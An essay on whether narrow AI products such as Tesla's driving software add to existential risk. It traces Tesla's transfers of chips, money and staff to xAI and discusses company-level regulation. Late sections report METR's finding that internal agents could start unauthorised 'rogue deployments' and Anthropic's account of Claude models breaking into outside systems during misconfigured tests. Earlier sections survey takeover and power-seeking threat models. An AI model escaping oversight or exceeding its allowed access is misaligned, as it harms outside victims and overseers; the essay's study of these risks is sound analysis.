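A single product's contribution may be too small to detect, but it adds to the effects of other products. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive kind is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

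AI systems cause local problems in the economy, politics or the armed forces. These problems spread, because a financial crisis affects elections and an election affects military spending. They also reinforce each other, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Each round of problems leaves institutions less able to correct the next mistake.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or each other can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Kasirzadeh's view, no single AI application is an immediate existential threat.

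However, not all the systems in the scenario are narrow. Recommendation and surveillance software may be, but personal assistants and agents that maintain themselves and do creative work are not. The scenario also includes laboratories that use AI to design deadlier pathogens, which would be a grave danger even in a healthy society. Without the general-purpose systems, the final attack would be harder to carry out and far fewer people would lose their jobs, since driving software would account for only a small part of that 40%.

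Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that the collapse would last. Economies and supply chains recovered from COVID-19, which is some evidence against a permanent collapse. To be existential, the collapse would have to lead to something else, such as a nuclear war that left people unable to rebuild. Kasirzadeh's weaker version, in which accumulated harm causes a catastrophe from which humanity could recover, is much easier to believe.

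### Unstoppable without general intelligence

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a reason permanent harm might not require a particularly intelligent machine. They call AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food. A large change that nobody can stop is likely to take away one of these eventually, unless someone takes great care to prevent it.

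Machines might not need general intelligence to be unstoppable. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system and make copies faster than the body can destroy them. Critch and Krueger think that machines able to copy themselves and consume resources too quickly for people to intervene would be unstoppable for the same reason. They suggest that outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers together, or manipulating nations into giving up control, might also be enough.

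A narrow system could therefore be an existential threat in principle, but only rapid self-copying looks much like a narrow skill. Doing all of science or outmanoeuvring governments would take very broad abilities. Driving software can't build cars, and its developers have to install each copy. In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that AI was then too limited to pose existential risks, and that autonomous vehicles endangered individual lives. AI has advanced enormously since, but their description of autonomous vehicles still fits.

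Their argument about combinations is more relevant to ordinary products. In one example, a group runs an AI system that develops other software but lacks a crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes unstoppable, though neither group built an unstoppable system. The example assumes a very capable system, but the published algorithm could be quite narrow.

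A milder version has already happened in finance. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms belonging to competing firms interacted in a way that sent American share prices plunging within minutes. No firm intended this "flash crash", and none of the programs needed to understand anything beyond trading. Prices mostly recovered the same day. Regulators introduced new rules, but another flash crash followed in August 2015. Narrow systems can therefore combine to cause a sudden failure, and fixing one such failure may not prevent the next. So far, people have been able to stop trading and repair the damage.

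### Narrow parts of a general whole

Many narrow systems could also add up to general intelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which companies keep building specialised services until the services together can do every useful task. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can keep extending itself. A car that holds a conversation is a small example, because it combines separate components for vision, planning and speech.

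Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS, Comprehensive AI Services, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence. A collection of narrow services can therefore be general. Drexler thinks this arrangement would be easier to control than a single superintelligent agent, since people could test each service and limit its job. But the services could still help malicious people, please users while harming them, or interact so that the whole behaved like an agent nobody designed.

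In such a world, driving would be one service among thousands, and removing it would leave nearly all the others intact. A service that designs other AI systems would matter far more, because it could build a replacement for any service that was missing.

People can supply missing abilities too. In a report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. All three matter for his question of when an AI system might try to take power for itself.

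A tool with only the first property could still be dangerous if a government did the planning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, served the goals of the people who released it. Someone with a far more powerful tool for hacking or propaganda might use it to gain lasting control of one or more countries, so a product's lack of goals is only partly reassuring. People are slower than machines, though, and those involved in a plot can refuse to help or expose it. The tool also has to confer a great deal of power. Propaganda software might do that, but driving software would give its user little power beyond control over cars.

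### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any plot or sudden collapse. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

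If AI did almost every job better and more cheaply, that need would disappear. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. Workers would earn and spend less, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse, because the companies gaining from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In the worst case, people could no longer afford food or energy because demand from machines had raised the price of land and power.

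Kulveit and colleagues contrast the AI in this account with earlier machines that took over specific tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people other things to do. The account is therefore not about narrow AI. Driving is a specific task too, so citing gradual disempowerment as a reason to fear driving software on its own is a misreading. A thousand specialised systems could have the same effect as one general system if they covered nearly every job, and driving software would then be part of the cause. But the danger would come from how many jobs the systems covered together, so most of it would remain if people drove all the cars.

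Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out most of society's resistance, in which people notice what is happening, organise and change course. This is a fair criticism of the overall direction of both accounts, but a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. The disagreement is about whether people would still have enough influence by the time they objected. Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make everything go smoothly either, since fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

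### Why reviewing products one at a time can miss the total

Suppose a regulator approves any product that adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. A thousand companies each submit a product that adds 1 in a million. Every product passes easily, but together they add about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit for a single product.

That calculation assumes that the risks add up. If Liu and colleagues are right that hazard, vulnerability and exposure multiply, the error can be larger. If one product doubles the hazard, another the vulnerability and a third the exposure, each doubles the risk when tested alone, but together they make it eight times as large. The result of a review would also depend on when it took place. If the risk starts at one unit, a product launched before the other two adds one unit, while the same product launched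 after them adds four.

A regulator could make the opposite mistake by treating every product as part of the problem. Some products reduce a hazard or make hospitals more resilient, so banning all thousand could leave people worse off. Estimating the combined effect requires examining how the products interact, including the helpful ones.

Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks across the whole banking system as well as at individual banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise calls for much of the work to be done after a product's release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Nobody yet knows what level of accumulated harm should prompt a warning, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question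 to later research. But some relevant facts are easy to count, such as how many people get their news through the same few recommendation systems, or how many hospitals would run short of supplies if one company's lorries stopped.

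## Tracing what a product gives to its maker's frontier work

A product that is harmless on the road can still help its maker build something dangerous. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", according to emails that became public during Musk's later dispute with OpenAI. Under this plan, self-driving software would sell cars, and the income would pay for AI research on the scale needed to compete with Google. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's leaders on 1 February and agreed with it, shortly before he told Pinker on 27 February that the AI in a car was narrow.

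Pinker couldn't have known about the emails, but the taunt comes closest to being right about plans like this one. How accurate it is depends on what Tesla's driving software has given a frontier developer and how much of that the developer would otherwise have lacked.

### Six channels

A product can contribute to frontier development through at least six channels, and each leaves different evidence.

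| Channel | What the product supplies | Evidence that the channel is open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Profit that the company puts into frontier work | Accounts showing that the product makes money and that the money moved |
| Data | Recordings or conversations to train on | A data licence, or training records that list the data |
| Computing power and chips | Processors, data centres or an earlier place in the queue for them | Delivery records, shared data centres, exchanged orders |
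| Staff | Engineers who gained their skills on the product | Job moves, or invoices for consulting |
| Shared models | Networks, code or methods that the frontier system reuses | Papers or release notes that name the parent model |
| Investor story | A promise that makes it easier to raise money | Prospectuses, and the price investors pay for the shares |

Evidence that a product is connected to frontier work doesn't show how much passes between them, or in which direction. When a carmaker installs a laboratory's chatbot in its cars, both companies use the same model, but the laboratory supplied it. The laboratory gains only a customer and perhaps some conversations to learn from.

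Tesla and xAI are easier to study than most pairs because they have been separate companies, both run by Elon Musk. Tesla's audit committee must approve any deal above $120,000 in which an insider such as Musk has a material interest, and Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an annual filing for 2025, lists those deals. If one company did both the product work and the frontier work, the same transfers might appear only in an internal budget.

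### Chips and engineers

In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal emails from NVIDIA, which makes most AI training chips. According to a memo from the previous December, Musk had redirected 12,000 H100 chips from Tesla to X, the social media company that worked closely with xAI. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to plug the chips in, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

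This is good evidence that Tesla could help Musk's other companies, since they benefited from its place in the queue. But the exchange only gave them chips earlier, without adding to the total supply. If all 12,000 arrived six months early, X and xAI gained 72,000 chip-months of computing. Colossus, the data centre that xAI opened later in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, could provide that much in about three weeks. If Musk was right about the warehouse, Tesla lost little by the exchange, though xAI still got chips sooner.

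Engineers also moved from Tesla to xAI. In April 2024 Musk confirmed that Ethan Knight, who had worked on computer vision at Tesla, was joining xAI, and said Knight would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. If so, xAI gained an engineer because of its connection with Tesla, without adding to the number working on frontier development as a whole. Two months later, Tesla shareholders sued Musk, alleging that he had diverted staff and chips to xAI.

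Tesla appears to have billed xAI for very little consulting. Its filing lists about $0.3 million in income from consulting and support for xAI in 2025, which would pay for roughly one experienced engineer. This figure wouldn't capture informal advice or an engineer who resigned from one company and joined the other.

### Grok in the car

Tesla began installing Grok in its cars in July 2025. A year later, Grok could make phone calls, find music and adjust the heating, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, also has Grok.

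Tesla's expenses under all its commercial, consulting and support agreements with xAI came to about $4.0 million in 2025. Even if all of it was for Grok, that would be a small sum for a company raising billions. The cars may be worth more to xAI as a way to reach users, and conversations with drivers could become training data.

Much more money went the other way. In 2025 Tesla earned about $430.1 million from xAI, mainly by selling it Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers that data centres can use to smooth their electricity supply. The Megapack may therefore have done more for frontier AI that year than any other Tesla product. Few people would think of a battery as an AI risk, and xAI could have bought batteries from another manufacturer, though perhaps not as quickly.

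Driving data is the channel with the least evidence. Tesla has recorded an enormous amount of video, which could help train a model that predicts how the physical world behaves. The filing doesn't mention a sale of driving data to xAI, although its broad phrase "commercial, consulting and support agreements" might cover one. A chatbot also has far less to learn from driving video than a robot does.

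In September 2024, after The Wall Street Journal reported talks about sharing Tesla's revenue with xAI, Musk said that conversations with xAI's engineers had helped Tesla with self-driving. He denied that Tesla needed to license anything from xAI, and said that xAI's models were far too big to run in a car.

### The $2 billion investment

The clearest transfer came on 16 January 2026, when Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of preferred shares in xAI's parent company. In a non-binding vote the previous November, holders of about 1.06 billion Tesla shares had supported such an investment and holders of 916 million had opposed it, while many abstained.

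SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, before Tesla had completed its $2 billion investment in xAI. Tesla's right to xAI shares became a right to SpaceX shares, and Tesla completed the investment on 12 March. At the combined company's reported value of $1.25 trillion, $2 billion would buy about 0.16% of it.

The change of owner makes the money harder to follow. SpaceX builds rockets and runs a satellite network as well as training Grok, and a dollar paid to SpaceX can go to any of the three. Even if SpaceX set aside the entire $2 billion for AI, it could spend less of its other money on AI and more on rockets. The investment moved money from a carmaker to the owner of a frontier developer, but it doesn't show how much more AI research took place as a result.

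### Digital Optimus and the failed merger

In March 2026 Musk announced a joint project of Tesla and xAI called Macrohard or Digital Optimus. It pairs Grok with a Tesla agent that watches a computer screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Grok does the slower planning, and the agent carries out each step. The agent runs on the chip that Tesla designed for its cars.

Digital Optimus is probably the clearest case of technology from the cars entering a general-purpose system. Like driving software, it would turn a few seconds of video into an immediate action. It would be able to do many kinds of office work, so it wouldn't be narrow, even though part of it came from a car. However, Musk's announcement only describes a plan. To judge how much the car technology contributes, an outsider would need to know whether the agent reuses the driving network's weights, only its design, or little more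 than the chip. They would also need to know how the system performs with another company's agent and chip instead.

A merger would have connected SpaceX and Tesla much more closely. In October 2026, special committees at both companies were discussing one, and Musk said it wasn't certain to happen (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). The companies' quarterly filings in early November still showed no agreed terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026).

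SpaceX and Tesla ended their merger talks on 7 December. In filings quoted in ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026), both companies attributed this to disagreement over price and other terms. SpaceX dissolved its committee and said it would continue with a "stand-alone strategy". Tesla's shares fell by more than 8% in early trading.

The failed merger matters more to the money channel than the investment did. At the end of September, Tesla held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 23 times its investment in SpaceX. A merged company could have moved that money into AI research without buying shares or negotiating with another board. Because the companies are still separate, Tesla would have to make and disclose another deal to invest more.

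### What Musk said under oath

Musk described Tesla's part in general AI in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. He had sued OpenAI, alleging that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit's real purpose was to help Musk's company xAI compete. Musk therefore had a reason to play down how much his companies' work overlapped with OpenAI's, while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had a reason to exaggerate the overlap.

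Musk testified that Tesla was not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was "literally just trying to make the car drive from A to B safely" (The Verge's live coverage, reproduced in techyes.pages.dev, *Tesla is not pursuing AGI*, 2026). He said xAI was pursuing AGI, but with a few hundred people, compared with several thousand at OpenAI.

Savitt then showed Musk a post from eight weeks earlier, 4 March 2026, that read "Tesla will be one of the companies to make AGI". Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026) reports that Musk answered "No" when asked whether Tesla had concrete plans to pursue AGI, and treats this as flatly contradicting the post. In The Verge's report, copied in AIChief's *Is Tesla really not working on AGI?*, Musk answered more fully that Tesla would probably make AGI in the long term but wasn't making it now. That answer is consistent with the post,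 which gave no date.

The remark about driving from A to B is harder to defend. Tesla was also developing a humanoid robot, and Musk had announced Digital Optimus the month before. In its July quarterly update, Tesla said that one of its data centres supported both car and robot software.

Other evidence at the trial concerned Musk's plans in 2018. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that when Musk left OpenAI, he planned to start an AGI competitor inside Tesla and keep it secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it" (techyes.pages.dev's *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026)). Brockman was a defendant, not a neutral witness. But Savitt also produced an email from Musk to Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. According to thevergenews.pages.dev's *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*, Musk wrote that he had lost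 confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google DeepMind and would try to build one through Tesla.

On 20 February 2018, a week before Musk's tweet to Pinker, OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving its board. So at about the time he was insisting in public that a car's AI is narrow, he was planning to use Tesla to build general AI. That supports Pinker's suspicion about the company much more than it supports any worry about the cars. But the plan doesn't show that Tesla contributed to frontier work, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI as a separate company.

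During the testimony, Savitt also asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and Musk said that it "creates some safety risk". Asked whether xAI therefore had that risk, he answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk added that he didn't object to for-profit AI companies as such, only to converting a nonprofit into one. His answer is a reason to care about what xAI receives from other products, but "some safety risk" could mean almost anything, from chatbot misbehavior to human extinction.

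### How much of Tesla's income comes from driving software

Tesla's accounts have no separate line for revenue from Full Self-Driving. Its income statements divide car revenue into sales, leasing and regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules. The number of subscriptions allows a rough estimate of Full Self-Driving revenue.

Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026 and revenue of $28.05 billion for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). If each subscriber paid $99 a month, the US price at the start of the year, the software brought in about $517 million that quarter, or 1.8% of revenue.

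The count includes people who bought the software outright. Treating them as subscribers spreads an $8,000 purchase over nearly seven years, which seems reasonable for a car. Prices also vary between countries, but even if the true figure were double, driving software would bring in less than 4% of Tesla's revenue.

Its share of profit is larger because another copy of the software costs very little to supply. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla credited subscriptions with part of the improvement in its profit margin on cars. If the whole $517 million counted as gross profit, it would be about 9% of Tesla's total for the quarter. But gross profit excludes the cost of developing the software. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development that quarter, and although this covered everything from batteries to robots, driving software may well cost more to develop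 than its subscribers pay.

The software also helps Tesla sell cars. More than 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America came with a subscription that quarter, and some of those buyers would have chosen another make without the software. Karpathy's plan was supposed to work this way, but no published figure shows how many such buyers there are.

### Attributing the $2 billion

xAI announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. Tesla's $2 billion was therefore at most 10% of the round. Tesla signed its agreement ten days after the announcement, so the money may have come on top of the $20 billion, in which case it was about 9% of a $22 billion total.

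Without Tesla, xAI would still have raised at least $18 billion, $3 billion more than its target. Other investors would probably have replaced most of Tesla's money if xAI had wanted them to. However, xAI didn't say that it had turned anybody away, so the round may have exceeded its target without being oversubscribed (that is, without investors asking for more shares than were on sale).

Driving software accounts for only part of Tesla's contribution. The calculation is

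extra share of the round = (T / R) × s × (1 − r),

where T is Tesla's investment, R is the size of the round, s is the share of Tesla's money that came from driving software, and r is the share that other investors would have replaced.

The estimate of s uses the year to March 2026, when Tesla paid. Tesla had about 1.09 million subscriptions on average that year, which at $99 a month comes to $1.3 billion, or 1.3% of its revenue and 7% of its gross profit. The value of r is a guess.

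| Assumption | s | r | Extra share of the round | Extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software paid for everything, and nobody would have replaced it | 100% | 0% | 10% | $2 billion |
| Share of gross profit, not replaced | 7% | 0% | 0.7% | $140 million |
| Share of gross profit, mostly replaced | 7% | 90% | 0.07% | $14 million |
| Share of revenue, mostly replaced | 1.3% | 90% | 0.013% | $2.6 million |
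| Fully replaced | Any | 100% | 0% | $0 |

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned. At that rate, $2 billion would last two months, $140 million about four days and $14 million about ten hours. The effect on research could be even smaller, because a company short of chips or electricity can't always speed up by spending more.

Any choice of s is somewhat arbitrary, because money from different sources is interchangeable. In the same year, Tesla earned about $1.8 billion from selling regulatory credits to rival carmakers, nearly enough to cover the investment. It would be as true to say that those carmakers paid for Tesla's stake in xAI as to say that driving software did. A cleaner approach is to ask whether Tesla would still have invested without driving software. It had $44 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025,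 so it could easily have afforded to if its business was otherwise much the same.

The low figures are open to a good objection. Suppose ten investors each put in $2 billion, and the others would have covered the gap if any one had stayed out. By this reasoning none of them made any difference, yet together they supplied the whole $20 billion. The 10% figure is Tesla's share of the money, while the figures near zero estimate what would have changed if Tesla alone had stayed out. A campaign to persuade one company should use the low figures, but a law that applied to every investor could affect the whole round. Neither figure determines whether Tesla deserves blame.

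A stronger xAI doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by the same amount. Musk testified that xAI was one of several companies working towards AGI and probably wouldn't get there first. Extra money for a company behind the leaders may do little to advance the best models. The money could still increase the risk by adding a competitor, if the leaders responded by spending less time on safety.

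### The story told to investors

Subscription income probably understates what driving software is worth to Tesla, because investors pay for what they expect the software to become. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero".

Judging by Tesla's share price, many investors seem to believe something similar. The shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October 2026, as 苏 reports, and the company had earned 91 cents a share over the previous four quarters. Investors were therefore paying about 425 times earnings, many times what they usually pay for carmakers. Some of that premium reflects hopes for robots and energy storage, so nobody can say exactly how much comes from hopes for driving.

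A high share price helps frontier research only if someone sells shares or uses them to buy something. Tesla raised about $12 billion in 2020 by selling new shares, and some of that money may still have been in its accounts when it invested in xAI. Companies also often use shares to buy each other, as SpaceX and Tesla could have done in a merger. If they had agreed on terms, hopes for robotaxis would have supported the shares of a company that trains frontier models.

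This channel could therefore have been the largest of the six, but for now it is mostly unused. SpaceX also needs this channel less now that its shares trade publicly and it can raise money without Tesla's help.

### What driving software takes away

Driving software needs many of the same chips and engineers as frontier models, so it also competes with them. Before the exchange that CNBC reported, Tesla was due to receive 12,000 processors that X and xAI wanted sooner. By mid-2026, Tesla had more than 205 megawatts of AI training capacity at its Texas data centres, more than double the amount six months earlier, which it uses for cars and robots. In a shortage, at least some of those chips would otherwise have gone to companies training chatbots.

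Over several years the effect could reverse. Orders from carmakers give chip manufacturers a reason to build more factories and design better processors that frontier developers can then buy. Tesla is one of many customers, so either effect is probably small.

The money is easier to compare. Tesla's operating profit fell by 56% in the third quarter of 2026 as it spent more on AI and its Optimus robot (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Its research and development spending rose by 69% from a year earlier, or about $1.1 billion. Two quarters of increases that size would exceed the whole investment in xAI. Some of this research could eventually help frontier developers, but much of it addressed problems that a chatbot company doesn't have, such as making a robot's hand.

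Karpathy's career shows how hard it is to work out whether a product company's hiring helps or hinders frontier work overall. Savitt pointed out at the trial that Musk had helped recruit Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla in 2017. For five years, one of the best-known researchers in the field worked mainly on cars while OpenAI developed the GPT models without him. He then returned to OpenAI for a year, and his experience at Tesla of training large networks on huge amounts of data may have made him a better engineer.

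### Waymo and Wayve

Waymo does not currently fund frontier AI research. On paper it has a much closer connection to a frontier laboratory than Tesla does, since Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and most of Waymo, but it has cost Alphabet money. Other Bets, the part of the group that includes Waymo, lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $1.6 billion. Google's advertising pays for DeepMind and has covered much of Waymo's losses. Alphabet made an operating profit of about $112 billion that year, so Waymo probably didn't leave DeepMind short of money.

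Most of the known technical help also goes from DeepMind to Waymo, which uses Gemini and a simulator built on a DeepMind model. DeepMind may learn something from how its models perform on real streets, and Alphabet could let DeepMind train on Waymo's recordings without selling them or announcing a deal. A model's training records would show whether DeepMind had done so, but companies seldom publish such records in enough detail. If Alphabet closed Waymo, DeepMind would lose a demanding user of its models and might gain some chips and engineers.

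Wayve, a British self-driving company, has no frontier laboratory for its products to support. It still buys NVIDIA chips, trains engineers who may later join OpenAI, and publishes research that anyone can use. In 2024, SoftBank led a $1.05 billion funding round for Wayve, joined by Microsoft and NVIDIA. All three have also invested in frontier developers, so some of that money might otherwise have gone to one of those developers.

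Wayve is a useful baseline for the others. Tesla would buy chips and train engineers even if Musk had never founded xAI, because it is a driving company. Only the exchanged chip orders, the $2 billion and Digital Optimus depend on its connection with xAI. The chip exchange gained a few weeks of computing at most, and other investors could probably have replaced most of the $2 billion. Digital Optimus is harder to quantify because its value depends on how much of the driving system it ends up including.

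## Deciding whether to judge the product apart from the company

If xAI has gained little from Tesla's driving software that it couldn't have found elsewhere, it seems unfair to count xAI's work against the software. But Elon Musk runs both companies, and someone who distrusts his decisions about frontier AI may not want to rely on his decisions in a car either. Two people can therefore agree on what Tesla has given xAI and still disagree about whether to judge the software apart from the company.

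### What would stay the same under another owner

Imagining a product's sale to another company is a rough way to separate facts about the product from facts about its owner. If Tesla sold its driving software to Toyota, along with the engineers and the data, the cars would at first crash as often as before and help as many people who can't drive. The sale would change where the profit went and who approved the next update. Nearly everything in the estimate of direct harm is about the product.

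Judging the product and the company together makes both harder to assess. A low safety grade for xAI doesn't help a driver predict whether the car will stop for a school bus, and a good crash record for the car might make people less worried about xAI than they should be.

Banning the software because of xAI could also fail to slow xAI down. Unless all of Tesla's investment is attributed to driving software, the software accounted for less than 1% of xAI's January funding round. A ban would remove that money, but it would also free some of Tesla's chips and engineers, and Musk could offer them to xAI. If the software was safer than human drivers, the ban would also lead to more road deaths.

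However, the owner affects how safe the software will be later. Toyota might test updates more or less carefully than Tesla. Tesla can change its software remotely, so the version a regulator tested in March may not be the one on the road in April. How much to trust the April version depends partly on the people who released it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares drugs with banks to explain when regulators need to look at a product's maker. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators mostly approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. Driving software is somewhere in between. Judging it properly means looking at how its maker tests and releases updates, but not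 at how the same company trains a chatbot.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that frontier AI is much more like banking and that the law should therefore cover the companies that develop it. Most proposals instead cover particular models, often those trained with more than a set amount of compute, or particular uses, such as hiring.

A compute threshold is arguably a poor way to pick out dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at maths and coding but probably used far less training compute than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Part of its ability came from computing for longer before it answered, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count. Rules for particular uses of AI come too late for dangers that arise during training, and they can burden people who pose no danger. Under one Texas bill,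 a small business might have had to write a risk management plan just to advertise a job on social media.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a company's valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the company's security systems. A company might also own a very capable agent that lacks information about making bioweapons and a weaker model that has it. Someone who examined each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

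Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI for a wide range of intellectual tasks. They offer the number only as an illustration and leave open what the rules would require, which could range from publishing safety information to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

SpaceX would almost certainly qualify because of xAI, but Tesla is harder to classify. Its research and development budget is far above $1 billion a year, but work on software that only drives wouldn't count towards the limit. Digital Optimus might count, because the suggested wording includes work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad ability. Musk's post that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI would weaken any argument that Tesla has no such aim. Courts and regulators have ways to stop a business from splitting itself up to avoid a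 rule, such as the common-control tests in banking. A similar test might treat Tesla and SpaceX as one developer, depending on how much control Musk has over each.

Other researchers prefer different triggers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that training compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition based on the capabilities that make a model risky. It is also unclear who would enforce rules for companies. Lawfare describes a proposal for an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics of such bodies worry that the industry will capture them or that their rules will be stifling.

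For non-frontier products, the most important criticism of a spending limit is that it misses dangerous work by small organisations. The university laboratories that make biological design tools spend far less than $1 billion a year on general AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, and they leave narrow systems out of their proposal. So their paper gives a good reason to supervise xAI as a company, but it doesn't support judging a car by its maker's chatbot.

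### Models that nobody can buy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that AI can be dangerous before a company releases it. Testing a product before sale makes sense when the main danger is to the customer, and METR gives crash tests for cars as an example. But a test just before release would come too late if a thief had already stolen a very capable model's weights, if employees had secretly misused the model, or if it had pursued goals its developers never intended while working inside the company.

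A driving model can't injure anyone while it is only stored on a server. If a competitor stole Tesla's driving model, Tesla would lose money, but the public would be in little extra danger. METR's argument therefore supports testing driving software as a product and frontier developers as companies.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected that second ability to become substantially more difficult to rule out within months.

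Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models. In July, one of these, Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had announced. Someone who judged Anthropic only by what it sold would have missed Model 2.

Unreleased models can affect outsiders too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed that case when it first searched about 141,000 records. It found the case in August, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The victims didn't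 have to be customers, and no product review would have found the problem.

xAI wasn't among the four companies in METR's report. METR let companies withdraw silently, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI refused, dropped out or never received an invitation.

### What company ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known rating of AI companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protections and plans for controlling future systems. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI got an F. The highest grade on existential safety was a D+. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

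None of the AI Safety Index's indicators concerns driving, and the experts graded neither Tesla nor Waymo. Someone who used the index to choose a robotaxi would pick Waymo because Google DeepMind outscored xAI. That might be the right choice, but the scores aren't a good reason for it. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores aren't a certification of how safely even the companies' own models perform.

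The index also partly measures whether companies cooperate with the institute. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, because the businesses using them can add their own safety controls. Axios also notes that several of the experts were already very worried about advanced AI.

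*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the written safety policies of twelve companies, using 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, but a company could score well and then ignore its policy.

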